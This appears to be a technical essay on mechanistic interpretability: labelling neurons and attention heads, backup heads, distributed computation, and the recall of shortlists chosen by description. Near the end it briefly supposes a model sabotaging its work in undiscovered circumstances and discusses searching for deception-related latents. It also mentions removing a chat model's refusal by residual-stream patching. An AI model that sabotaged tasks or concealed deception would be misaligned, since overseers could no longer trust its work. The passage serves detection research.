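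The researchers' best guess is that the answer selection head has one general function, helping the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying what the model is about to mention. But they looked at only a handful of examples and could not describe the function precisely enough to test it. A catalogue entry such as "content marked as relevant" would fit almost any example of a head copying something, so nobody could use it to predict when the head will be active.

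There is also some doubt about the multiple-choice mechanism. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models on prompts that listed the options before the question. In general, a model cannot mark an option as correct before it has read the question, yet nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in either order. These heads could still use a "correct answer" latent when the question comes first and different information when the options come first. If they do, a label that mentions correct answers is too narrow for them.

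A label can also be too broad. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023) found "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla that attend to the letter of the right option in multiple-choice questions. They suspected that these heads pick out the nth item in a list. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the part of the heads' activity they had identified recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla did badly on that version.

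### Information that the text does not show

The third head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, but its examples make little sense at first. It attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

Luger and colleagues guessed that the head picks out the item that does not belong. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities and said all were in one country, when one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing a city at random would have picked the foreign one 20 per cent of the time.

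This behaviour comes from the head's weights, which reverse the similarity between the vectors for a country and its own cities. Their average cosine similarity is 0.17 in the residual stream and −0.47 after the head transforms them. For foreign cities, the similarity after the transformation is about 0. The head therefore gives its lowest scores to the country's own cities.

This is strong evidence that the head performs this function on sentences of this kind. But on ordinary text, some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from the same region. The researchers believe they have isolated only part of what the head does.

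In one confusing example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The explanation involves composition, in which one head adds information at a token and a later head reads it there.

Kamath and colleagues describe a simpler case of composition. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Early heads add to the position of the first "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to the first "Sally" because they match positions that hold the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this information from what the later heads could match, the model suggested generic names for aunts instead.

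In the Zambian text, an earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and added information about Zambia at "a". The third head responded to the mismatch between Zambia and Ivory Coast. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other 51 African countries instead, the median was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but still far below 0.87. The mismatch therefore seems to be only part of the reason for the original attention.

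Anyone describing this head from its attention patterns would see a country's name attending to "a" and probably dismiss it as noise. Neurons can be misread in the same way. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small whose combined output is roughly a summary of the surrounding text. At the word "the", neuron 704 uses this summary to distinguish Commonwealth from American English, based on earlier words such as "colour" or "color". A description focused on the active token would mention only "the".

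### How the choice of text affects a label

When a unit's label comes from one task, people who study another task may overlook it. Kamath and colleagues found heads that seem to check whether parts of a statement agree. The same heads responded to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "18+5=23?", but a catalogue based only on the first question might have listed them under colours. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) likewise found heads in translation models that served several of the relations between words it tested.

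Using general text avoids this bias but can miss rare functions. Suppose 1 per cent of a head's strong activations come from multiple-choice questions. A random sample of 20 would have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one, and a catalogue built from the strongest examples might never include any.

Heads that matter for a task can also look unremarkable on generic text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) predicts what heads do from their average behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, some heads that carry information about which task to perform were among the most predictable on generic text. Someone who discarded heads that seemed uninteresting could easily discard these.

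### The cost of better labels

One remedy is to record the context in which each label holds. Kissane and colleagues compared two known induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small and found that one works mainly when at least the last two tokens match an earlier passage. When they changed real examples so that only one token matched, that head's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still scored 0.43. "Induction after two matching tokens" is therefore a more useful label for the first head than "induction".

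Labels like this apply only to contexts that somebody has studied, so the catalogue may have nothing relevant to a new behaviour. They also take more work to produce. The code that Luger and colleagues released needs a pass over a collection of texts for each model, and a trained set of latents to explain why a head attends to a particular token. People then have to think of controlled sentences like those about the five cities.

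Another option is to give each unit several entries, as *NeuronScope* does for neurons. This would suit the line width head, but it makes searches less precise. With three entries for each of Llama's 1,024 heads, a search would cover 3,072 entries, and a match with any of a head's three entries would put it on the shortlist. The researcher would still have to find out which function was active on the prompt. More entries would not help with a general function either, because the catalogue would only list more of the tasks in which it appears.

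SAE latents replace a unit with smaller ones that ideally have one function each. Kissane and colleagues used them to study a task in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. Earlier research had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal was. Three latents suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and" in a phrase like "John and Mary". In a patching test, changing the names and their positions but keeping this order preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, while changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent.

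The latents have to be trained for each model, and they lose some information. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs in one layer of GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstruction, the reconstruction recovered between 76 and 99 per cent of the performance lost by setting those outputs to zero, depending on the layer. The latents also describe only what the heads output, not why the heads attend where they do.

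Latents can make the problem worse when a head performs a general function. Each latent adds information in a single direction, so a head that can copy any word needs a separate latent for each word or group of words. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction latents, including one just for predicting "board". The answer selection head would probably need many latents too, and a searcher would have to recognise that their narrow entries describe parts of one function.

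Barez and colleagues list further problems with SAEs. Some latents are never active, some duplicate each other, and a specific latent can take over cases that a more general one should cover. Retraining an SAE from a different random start can also produce different latents, which then need new descriptions.

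## Behaviours spread over many units

Even a catalogue that describes every unit correctly may give little help in finding the cause of a behaviour, because the behaviour may not depend on any particular unit. Many units may each contribute a little, a group may represent a concept that none of its members represents alone, or spare units may take over when the usual ones fail.

### Small contributions and shared patterns

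Ferrando and colleagues show that a model's logits are a sum of direct contributions from its components, so many small contributions can produce a large effect. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.03 to the logit difference between "are" and "is". The total is 3, which makes "are" about 20 times as probable as "is". Removing one neuron lowers the difference to 2.97, and "are" is still 19.5 times as probable. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would probably conclude that none of them mattered, even though ablating all 100 together would leave the model with no preference. A shortlist of ten of these neurons would have perfect precision but account for only a tenth of the logit difference.

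Superposition is a different kind of spreading, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across several neurons. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a concept can be distributed over many units to work by Hinton and others in 1986.

Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example. Suppose that chess sets their activations to (1, 0), tax to (−0.5, 0.87) and rivers to (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can detect a concept by multiplying the current activations by that concept's pattern and adding up the products:

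| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Chess score | Tax score | Rivers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Rivers | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Tax, with neuron 2 set to 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If later units ignore negative scores, they detect only the concept that is present. Setting neuron 2 to 0 leaves them unable to distinguish tax from rivers. The arrangement also depends on the concepts rarely appearing together. In a text about both tax and rivers, each scores only 0.5, and in a text about all three concepts, the patterns cancel out.

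A catalogue would probably describe neuron 1 as "chess", because chess activates it most, but the neuron also helps represent the other two concepts. In a real model, a pattern can involve far more neurons. If a pattern of length 1 is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, each has an activation of only about 0.03, so the texts that activate any one of them most will probably be about something else. SAEs are meant to find the patterns themselves.

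### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Spare units make the cause of a behaviour harder to locate even when each unit has a clear function and a large effect, as in the earlier example where either of two units was enough to produce the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues came across spare units in GPT-2 small while studying how the model works out which of two people receives something (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John hands over a drink, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". The model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

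Three "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. When the researchers ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one paid more attention to the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Someone relying on descriptions of the heads' normal behaviour would therefore have found only about half of the backups.

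The final circuit had 26 heads and reproduced 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. But when the researchers ablated certain sets of these heads in both the circuit and the whole model, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart. The model evidently had other ways of completing the sentence that the circuit did not include.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. A year later, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. For ablations in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention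 layer contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3. They found such compensation for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually partial, and for the same head it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes ablating a head even improved the model's prediction.

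Perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation for an ablated head came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Ablating a head tends to make the stream's numbers smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. This doesn't require any other unit to take over. Small sets of neurons also compensated, but they differed between prompts, so a catalogue could not list a fixed set of substitutes for each head.

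### How dormant are the backups?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant unit. The two can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone. Researchers can tell them apart only by disabling the main units first:

growth = effect of ablating the unit with the main units removed − effect with them in place

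They tested this on the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small after removing the three name movers. Their score ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best attribution method applied to the intact model and 50 per cent for guessing. When they removed other sets of three heads instead, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the score was not just picking out heads that respond to any disruption.

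Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on the test prompts, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their usual outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups compensate for the removed heads, but the method works only if researchers already know the main units. The evidence is weaker for other circuits, where the correlation between the score and measured compensation averaged only 0.12 across 12 tests.

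The backups were already contributing 0.57 before the researchers removed anything, so they were not fully dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation reveals a relationship between units that exists all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal from the neurons most responsible for the judgement. Within the normal range of the signal, the contribution of a later unit roughly followed a straight line:

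contribution = b + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the information about whether the statement is true, and −1 gives the signal for the opposite answer. If b is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the unit normally contributes −0.3, which counts against the right answer. With the main signal at 0, it contributes 0.2. A researcher who saw only this second result might think the unit had switched on because the signal was removed.

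Of 81 later units and directions, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between. The same rule held for seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit, and all seven had negative slopes.

The researchers calculated from the weights alone how well a main neuron's output matched what each later unit reads from the residual stream. The correlation between this match and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models, so people who build catalogues could list likely substitutes before ablating anything. But the calculation does not show whether a unit opposes or reinforces the signal, and the researchers tested it on only one task.

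Units can also cancel each other out when none are missing. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. A catalogue could therefore correctly describe what a neuron adds to the stream even if the next layer removes most of it. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

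### Arithmetic by many small rules

Llama 3 8B spreads its arithmetic over many neurons whose individual functions are fairly clear. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLP blocks involved. A few heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer.

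Within those blocks, the researchers patched neurons individually and kept the 200 with the largest effects in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 for each of the four operations. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many of them followed simple rules. One was active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns in a single input, such as whether the first number was even.

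No single rule has to give the exact answer. A rule that favours numbers from 150 to 180 and another that favours numbers ending in 8 would together leave only 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". A program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule. It counted a match if the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped enough with those the rule covered.

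When the researchers ablated all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the questions that rule covered fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall further because the other rules still supported the right answer and some of the neurons had not followed their rule consistently.

They then worked out which rules should apply to each question and ablated the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

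This is some of the best evidence that labels can predict which neurons matter for a particular prompt. But the researchers had already selected the neurons by patching and had designed the labels for arithmetic, so a general catalogue's broader labels would probably do worse.

Even good labels may not explain a particular mistake. The researchers compared 50 questions that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Someone looking for the cause of such a mistake might find that many neurons together gave the correct answer too little support, with no single neuron at fault.

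### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Researchers often check whether a model stores something in a particular place by trying to change it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers.

To locate a fact such as "Paris is located in France", they used causal tracing. They added noise to the stored numbers for "Paris", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the probability of "France" came back. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a different answer.

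Edits did not work best at the layers that causal tracing picks out, although they should if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

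Part of the reason is that edits succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain. On average, they achieved over 96 per cent of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. This also makes a successful edit weak evidence of where the fact was stored, because the same edit would probably have worked in many other places.

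Defenders of causal tracing could reply that tracing restores activity to recover a correct answer, whereas the edit changes weights to produce a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried edits closer to tracing, in which they added noise to the subject and changed the weights so that the model gave the correct answer anyway. The tracing results predicted to some extent how well these edits worked, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor. Tracing may therefore show where information about a fact is present without showing the best place to change it.

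The same caution applies to units found through a catalogue. Suppressing the "Bible verses" neurons made Llama better at comparing decimals, but a change at one point in a model can correct an error that began somewhere else.

### Several correct circuits

People who look for "the" mechanism of a behaviour assume there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every candidate mechanism. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

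A network can compute XOR in different ways. It can check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answer 1 if the first check is true and the second is false. Or it can check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either check is true. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so patching should be able to show which one a network uses.

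The researchers began with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They tested whether changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched the network in several different places. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding circuits that computed XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in them. Many circuits worked without error, and each had several consistent interpretations.

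In the XOR network, the same neurons can support incompatible accounts of what they compute. This goes beyond the problem of backup units, where the model really contains two interchangeable circuits and a complete account would describe both. Better descriptions of the neurons would not necessarily resolve the conflict, because different labels can fit the same activity.

A shortlist is harder to score when two separate circuits each reproduce the behaviour. A shortlist that contains only the first circuit has a recall of 100 per cent measured against that circuit and zero against the other. Researchers who report recall therefore need to state how they decided which units matter.

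Méloux and colleagues suggest that people could either accept several explanations, if each one helps to predict or control the model's behaviour, or adopt stricter criteria. It is unclear how far their results apply to language models. A larger model can be tested on many more inputs, which should rule out some explanations, but it also has many more units, which make new explanations possible.

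### When a few units are enough

Some behaviours are easier to locate. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce Llama's choice of verb, and in the true-or-false experiment most of the effect came from far fewer. Ahmad and colleagues found one especially important neuron in Llama 3 8B and two in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. Giving these neurons the activations they have for the opposite answer removed 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the correct answer.

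A search of labels could have found all seven neurons, since they all appeared when the researchers searched the models' weights for units that promote or suppress words related to truth. But the same search returned dozens of other units and directions, some of which had no effect or worked against the right answer. The researchers used interventions to identify which of the results were important.

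*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, which describes about 20 hours of exploratory work, contrasts two behaviours in small Gemma models. Patching one neuron in Gemma 2 2B raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15.4 per cent on a prompt that the model would normally answer with "Austin". In the chat version of the model, steering selected neurons did not stop it refusing a harmful request. It stopped refusing only when the residual stream was patched in every layer and at every position in the prompt. This does not show how widely refusal is spread, because a smaller set of changes that nobody tried might also have worked.

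These studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why some behaviours depend on fewer units. One likely reason is the number of possible answers. A single signal can separate "true" from "false", but the arithmetic prompts allowed any whole number up to 1,000. The units' position in the network probably matters too. Near the output, a few neurons can carry a result that many earlier units helped to compute, so the last step may look simple even if the whole mechanism is not. The choice of prompts also affects the result, because comparing two closely matched prompts leaves out everything the model does for both.

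Researchers can get some idea of how a behaviour is spread by ablating the shortlisted units separately and then all together. If 100 neurons each add 0.03, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. A larger joint effect suggests that some units compensate when others are removed. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A smaller joint effect suggests that the units depend on one another, because removing any one of them prevents the rest from working. The comparison can reveal backups only if they are on the shortlist.

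## What is lost when candidates are discarded by their labels

Ablating the units on a shortlist does not test the units left off it. Someone who searches Llama's catalogue for "Bible verses" and keeps the best 500 matches also discards 458,252 neurons, usually without looking at any of them. The risk of relying on the search depends on how many relevant neurons it discards.

### Precision, recall and lift

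Three numbers describe how well a filter works:

precision = relevant units on the shortlist / all units on the shortlist

recall = relevant units on the shortlist / all relevant units

lift = precision / share of all units that are relevant

A lift of 1 means that the shortlist is no better than a random selection.

Suppose that 257 of Llama's 458,752 neurons (0.056 per cent) matter to a behaviour, which is the size of the Dallas circuit that Arora and colleagues found by attribution. Suppose also that a search of the descriptions returns 500 neurons with a lift of 50 (an invented figure). The precision is then 2.8 per cent, so about 14 of the 500 neurons matter, compared with 0.28 on average in a random selection of 500. The search looks very successful, but its recall is only about 5 per cent because it discarded the other 243 relevant neurons.

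Recall equals lift multiplied by the share of units that the shortlist keeps. At a lift of 50, a recall of 90 per cent would require a shortlist of about 8,300 neurons. In practice the shortlist would have to be longer, because the best matches come first, so the lift would probably fall as the list grew.

Low precision mainly wastes time, since testing the 500 neurons will show which 486 do not matter. Low recall is harder to correct because, as Kramár and colleagues point out about attribution, finding the missed units would mean testing all the others, which a shortlist is supposed to avoid.

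A recall of 5 per cent may be enough for someone who only wants to change a behaviour, if the 14 neurons have a large effect. Explaining a mechanism is more demanding because every step has to be represented. Suppose a mechanism has six necessary steps, each carried out by one unit, and each unit has a 0.8 probability of passing the filter. If the units pass or fail independently, all six survive only 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). For a 90 per cent chance of keeping all six, each unit would need a probability of about 0.98.

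A mechanism with spare units is less likely to lose a whole step. If each step had three interchangeable units, at least one unit would survive for every step 95 per cent of the time. The units' chances of survival may also not be independent. If one weakness in the catalogue affects all six descriptions, the units will tend to be kept or discarded together, which makes it more likely that all six survive but also more likely that none does.

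### Which relevant units a search discards

Some units have no usable description. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used SAE latents from Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose training examples for other models, and looked up the four highest-ranked latents on Neuronpedia. One had no description, and two had descriptions but no example texts to check them against. The fourth was described as "numbers after quotes", but its examples included the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". The ranking was based on how strongly and consistently latents were active on the training data, so these four may not have a large effect on any behaviour. But they were prominent in two different datasets, and a search of descriptions could easily miss them.

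A missing label is some evidence that a neuron is less important, but discarding all unlabelled neurons would still remove many that the model uses. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares dropping neurons classed as "unknown" from a model that answers questions about images with dropping the same share of neurons at random. At the largest reported share, accuracy fell from 65.6 to 58.9 per cent without the unknown neurons and to 54.3 per cent without the random ones. At all four reported shares, dropping the unknown neurons reduced accuracy a little over half as much as dropping random ones.

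Units that suppress an output are easy to miss for a different reason. Someone asking why a model gives an answer naturally looks for units that promote it. In a study of true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues found a neuron in Qwen2.5 7B that works against the correct verdict. Replacing this neuron's activity with its activity on the opposite statement increased the model's preference for the correct verdict by 5.7, summed over true and false statements. That is a large effect for one neuron, since the total for the whole model was 18.8. Someone who kept only the neurons that support the right answer would discard it.

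Descriptions can record suppression if the people who make them ask for it. *ADAG*, for example, uses a language model to describe a neuron's effects and gives the model negative scores for the words that the neuron suppresses.

A search for units labelled with a particular task may miss general-purpose units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 whole MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the token that marks the start of the text, and the other two attend to the tokens that matter for whichever task the model is doing. A search for "addition" would probably discard all three. Yet when Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits, ablating the parts that both shared did the most damage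 on every task except addition. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, so this problem is probably worse in a search for heads than in a search for neurons.

Discarding units by their labels can remove ones like the "provocative" latent in OpenAI's case studies, whose label described another function, political argument. It is also a mistake to keep a unit just because its label fits the behaviour. The name latents that Munigety studied responded selectively but had only a small effect on the model's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings from vision networks, where a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance to the task. It also describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex. After excluding the neurons that responded selectively to features of a task, researchers could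 still read those features from the combined activity of the rest. A filter that kept only neurons with clear labels would have discarded that information.

### Using a description as a prior

A filter treats every unit without a matching description as if it could not matter. The alternative is to use the description as a prior, which is a starting estimate that later evidence can raise or lower. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

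odds after = odds before × P(evidence | unit matters) / P(evidence | unit does not matter)

The odds are the chance that the unit matters divided by the chance that it does not. The fraction on the right compares how likely the evidence is in the two cases.

In the illustrative example, the odds that a randomly chosen neuron is relevant are 257 to 458,495, or about 1 to 1,784. The search matched 14 of the 257 relevant neurons (5.4 per cent) and 486 of the others (0.106 per cent). A relevant neuron is therefore about 51 times as likely to have a matching description, and a match raises the odds of relevance to about 1 to 35.

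The next piece of evidence is the neuron's attribution. Suppose that 90 per cent of relevant neurons have an attribution above some threshold, compared with 0.5 per cent of irrelevant ones. These figures are also invented. A high attribution then multiplies the odds by 180:

| Evidence about the neuron | Odds that it matters | Chance that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,784 | 0.06% |
| Matching description | 1 to 35 | 2.8% |
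| Matching description, high attribution | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| No matching description | 1 to 1,885 | 0.05% |
| No matching description, high attribution | 1 to 10 | 8.7% |

About 219 of the 257 relevant neurons have no matching description, so the lack of one hardly changes the odds that a neuron is relevant. A neuron with a high attribution and no matching description is three times as likely to be relevant as one chosen by its description alone. Filtering by description before calculating attributions would remove all the relevant neurons that lack a matching description.

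Multiplying by 51 and then by 180 assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent both among neurons that matter and among those that don't. They probably aren't. A neuron with a matching description is more likely to be active on prompts about that subject, and attribution multiplies activity by gradient. Irrelevant neurons with matching descriptions may therefore pass the attribution threshold more often than other irrelevant neurons, which would make 84 per cent too high.

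The prior is still useful for deciding what to test first. In the example, about 15 neurons have both a matching description and a high attribution. A researcher could start with those and then test the roughly 2,500 neurons that have only a high attribution. If the first 15 explain little of the behaviour, the others are still available.

### When a shortlist saves work

For Llama, shortlisting 500 neurons by description instead of by attribution saves only three passes out of 503, and in the example it loses 95 per cent of the relevant neurons. The descriptions already exist, so searching them takes almost no computation, while attribution scores every neuron with two forward passes and one backward pass. With either method, patching the 500 neurons separately for one pair of prompts then takes 500 runs of the model, compared with 458,752 for patching every neuron.

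This comparison applies whenever the behaviour has a differentiable measure, such as a logit difference. Attribution also makes errors, but researchers can reduce them without using descriptions. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Some were sampled across the range from low to high attribution, and the rest had the highest attributions. They used the typical error in the sample to correct the attributions of all the neurons they had not patched.

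This took between 1.3 and 2.1 seconds per layer for each prompt, depending on the task. The average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than if the researchers had spent the same time testing only the neurons with the highest attributions. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, which the researchers had identified by patching every neuron. At that speed, all 42 layers of the model would take at most a minute and a half per prompt, so a catalogue could save little time.

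Researchers can also save slower methods for doubtful cases. Zhang and Wang's check for unreliable attributions flagged between 7 and 19 per cent of the components in three small models. Applying a more computationally intensive correction to only those components lowered the median error by 10 to 30 per cent.

Pruning saves more computation when each test requires a model to write many answers and another model to grade them. If a test needed 50 graded answers, testing two million latents would take 100 million answers, while testing 1,000 would take 50,000. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that OpenAI's earlier study preselected latents for this reason, although doing so could miss the most important ones. Researchers can still use attribution to choose which latents to steer, as the two did in their own study. Descriptions could help order that shortlist or add a few candidates that attribution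 missed.

Searching by description is easiest to justify when nobody can produce the behaviour on demand. For example, researchers might worry that a model would sabotage its work in circumstances they have not yet discovered. They could write a sabotaged answer themselves and calculate attributions for it, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on answers the model has generated, because those reflect what caused its behaviour. If researchers have no sabotaged answers from the model, it may be reasonable to start by searching for latents related to deception and steering with them.

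### Auditing the discarded units

Researchers who do prune by description can check what they lost by testing a random sample of the discarded units. If the shortlist contains k relevant units, and a sample of n out of N discarded units contains h relevant ones, then

estimated recall = k / (k + N × h/n)

Relevant units are rare, so they are hard to find by sampling the discarded candidates. In the example, 243 of the 458,252 discarded neurons matter. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.5 relevant neurons on average, and would contain none 59 per cent of the time. Even if a sample contained none, at 95 per cent confidence there could still be about 1,370 relevant neurons among those discarded, and the shortlist's recall could be as low as 1 per cent. To establish that the shortlist had found about half of the relevant neurons, a researcher would have to test some 83,000 discarded neurons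 and find none relevant. This is feasible if each test is a single run of the model, but not if each requires graded answers.

A more efficient audit would sample discarded units with high attributions more heavily. In the example, about 2,500 discarded neurons have high attributions, and a random sample of 300 of them would contain about 26 that matter. Scaling this up to all 2,500 gives an estimate of 217 missed neurons and a recall of about 6 per cent, close to the true figure. The audit should also include some neurons with low attributions, because attribution can be wrong.

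The sample has to be random within each group. Zhang and colleagues found that errors measured on the neurons with the highest attributions did not reliably predict the errors on other neurons. Using those errors to correct the estimates for untested neurons made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Results from a shortlist could be similarly misleading about the units it leaves out.

For some behaviours, testing units one at a time would be too unreliable. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by their effect on reasoning, once on each half of the data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. Adding up the separate effects did not solve the problem, because in 90 per cent of 50 groups the total had the opposite sign to the effect of ablating the whole group.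 An audit of a behaviour like this should therefore ablate random groups of discarded units and look more closely at any group with a large effect. It should also repeat the test with the shortlisted units ablated, because backup units may have no visible effect until then.

Kramár and colleagues checked low-scoring units by patching them in random groups, and these groups can also help identify single units that matter. For each unit, they compared the average effect of patching groups that contained it with the average for groups that did not. A large difference would suggest that attribution had missed an important unit. The method assumes that the effects of separate units roughly add up, so it is less suitable for behaviours with backup units.

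Researchers can test every combination of neurons in a small group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes measuring the effect of all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. Six of the 12 had the largest measured effects, and the other six were the next highest by attribution, so the selection could include neurons that were weak on their own but important in combination. An audit could likewise test every combination of a few neurons from the shortlist and a few from the discarded units.

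Researchers have measured recall for shortlists based on attribution or activity. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many model runs each needed to find and confirm all, or 90 per cent, of the most important units. Zhang and colleagues checked their ten largest effects against a complete test of each layer. In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, a shortlist of the top 100 latents by activity would have had a recall of 40 per cent. The vision-language experiment comes closer to an audit of labels, but it measured how much accuracy fell when unlabelled neurons were dropped, not how many of those neurons mattered.

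The choice of prompts and attribution method can change which units count as relevant, and so change the recall. Li and Subramani traced a separate neuron circuit for each example of a task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of these circuits typically made up only about 4 per cent of each one. Two attribution methods also gave different circuits for the same task. Of the neurons in either circuit, only 16 per cent were in both. The same shortlist could therefore have a high recall on one set of prompts and a low one on another, so an audit needs to use prompts that produce the behaviour researchers want to explain. If nobody can produce the behaviour, researchers have no such prompts and cannot measure the search's recall.
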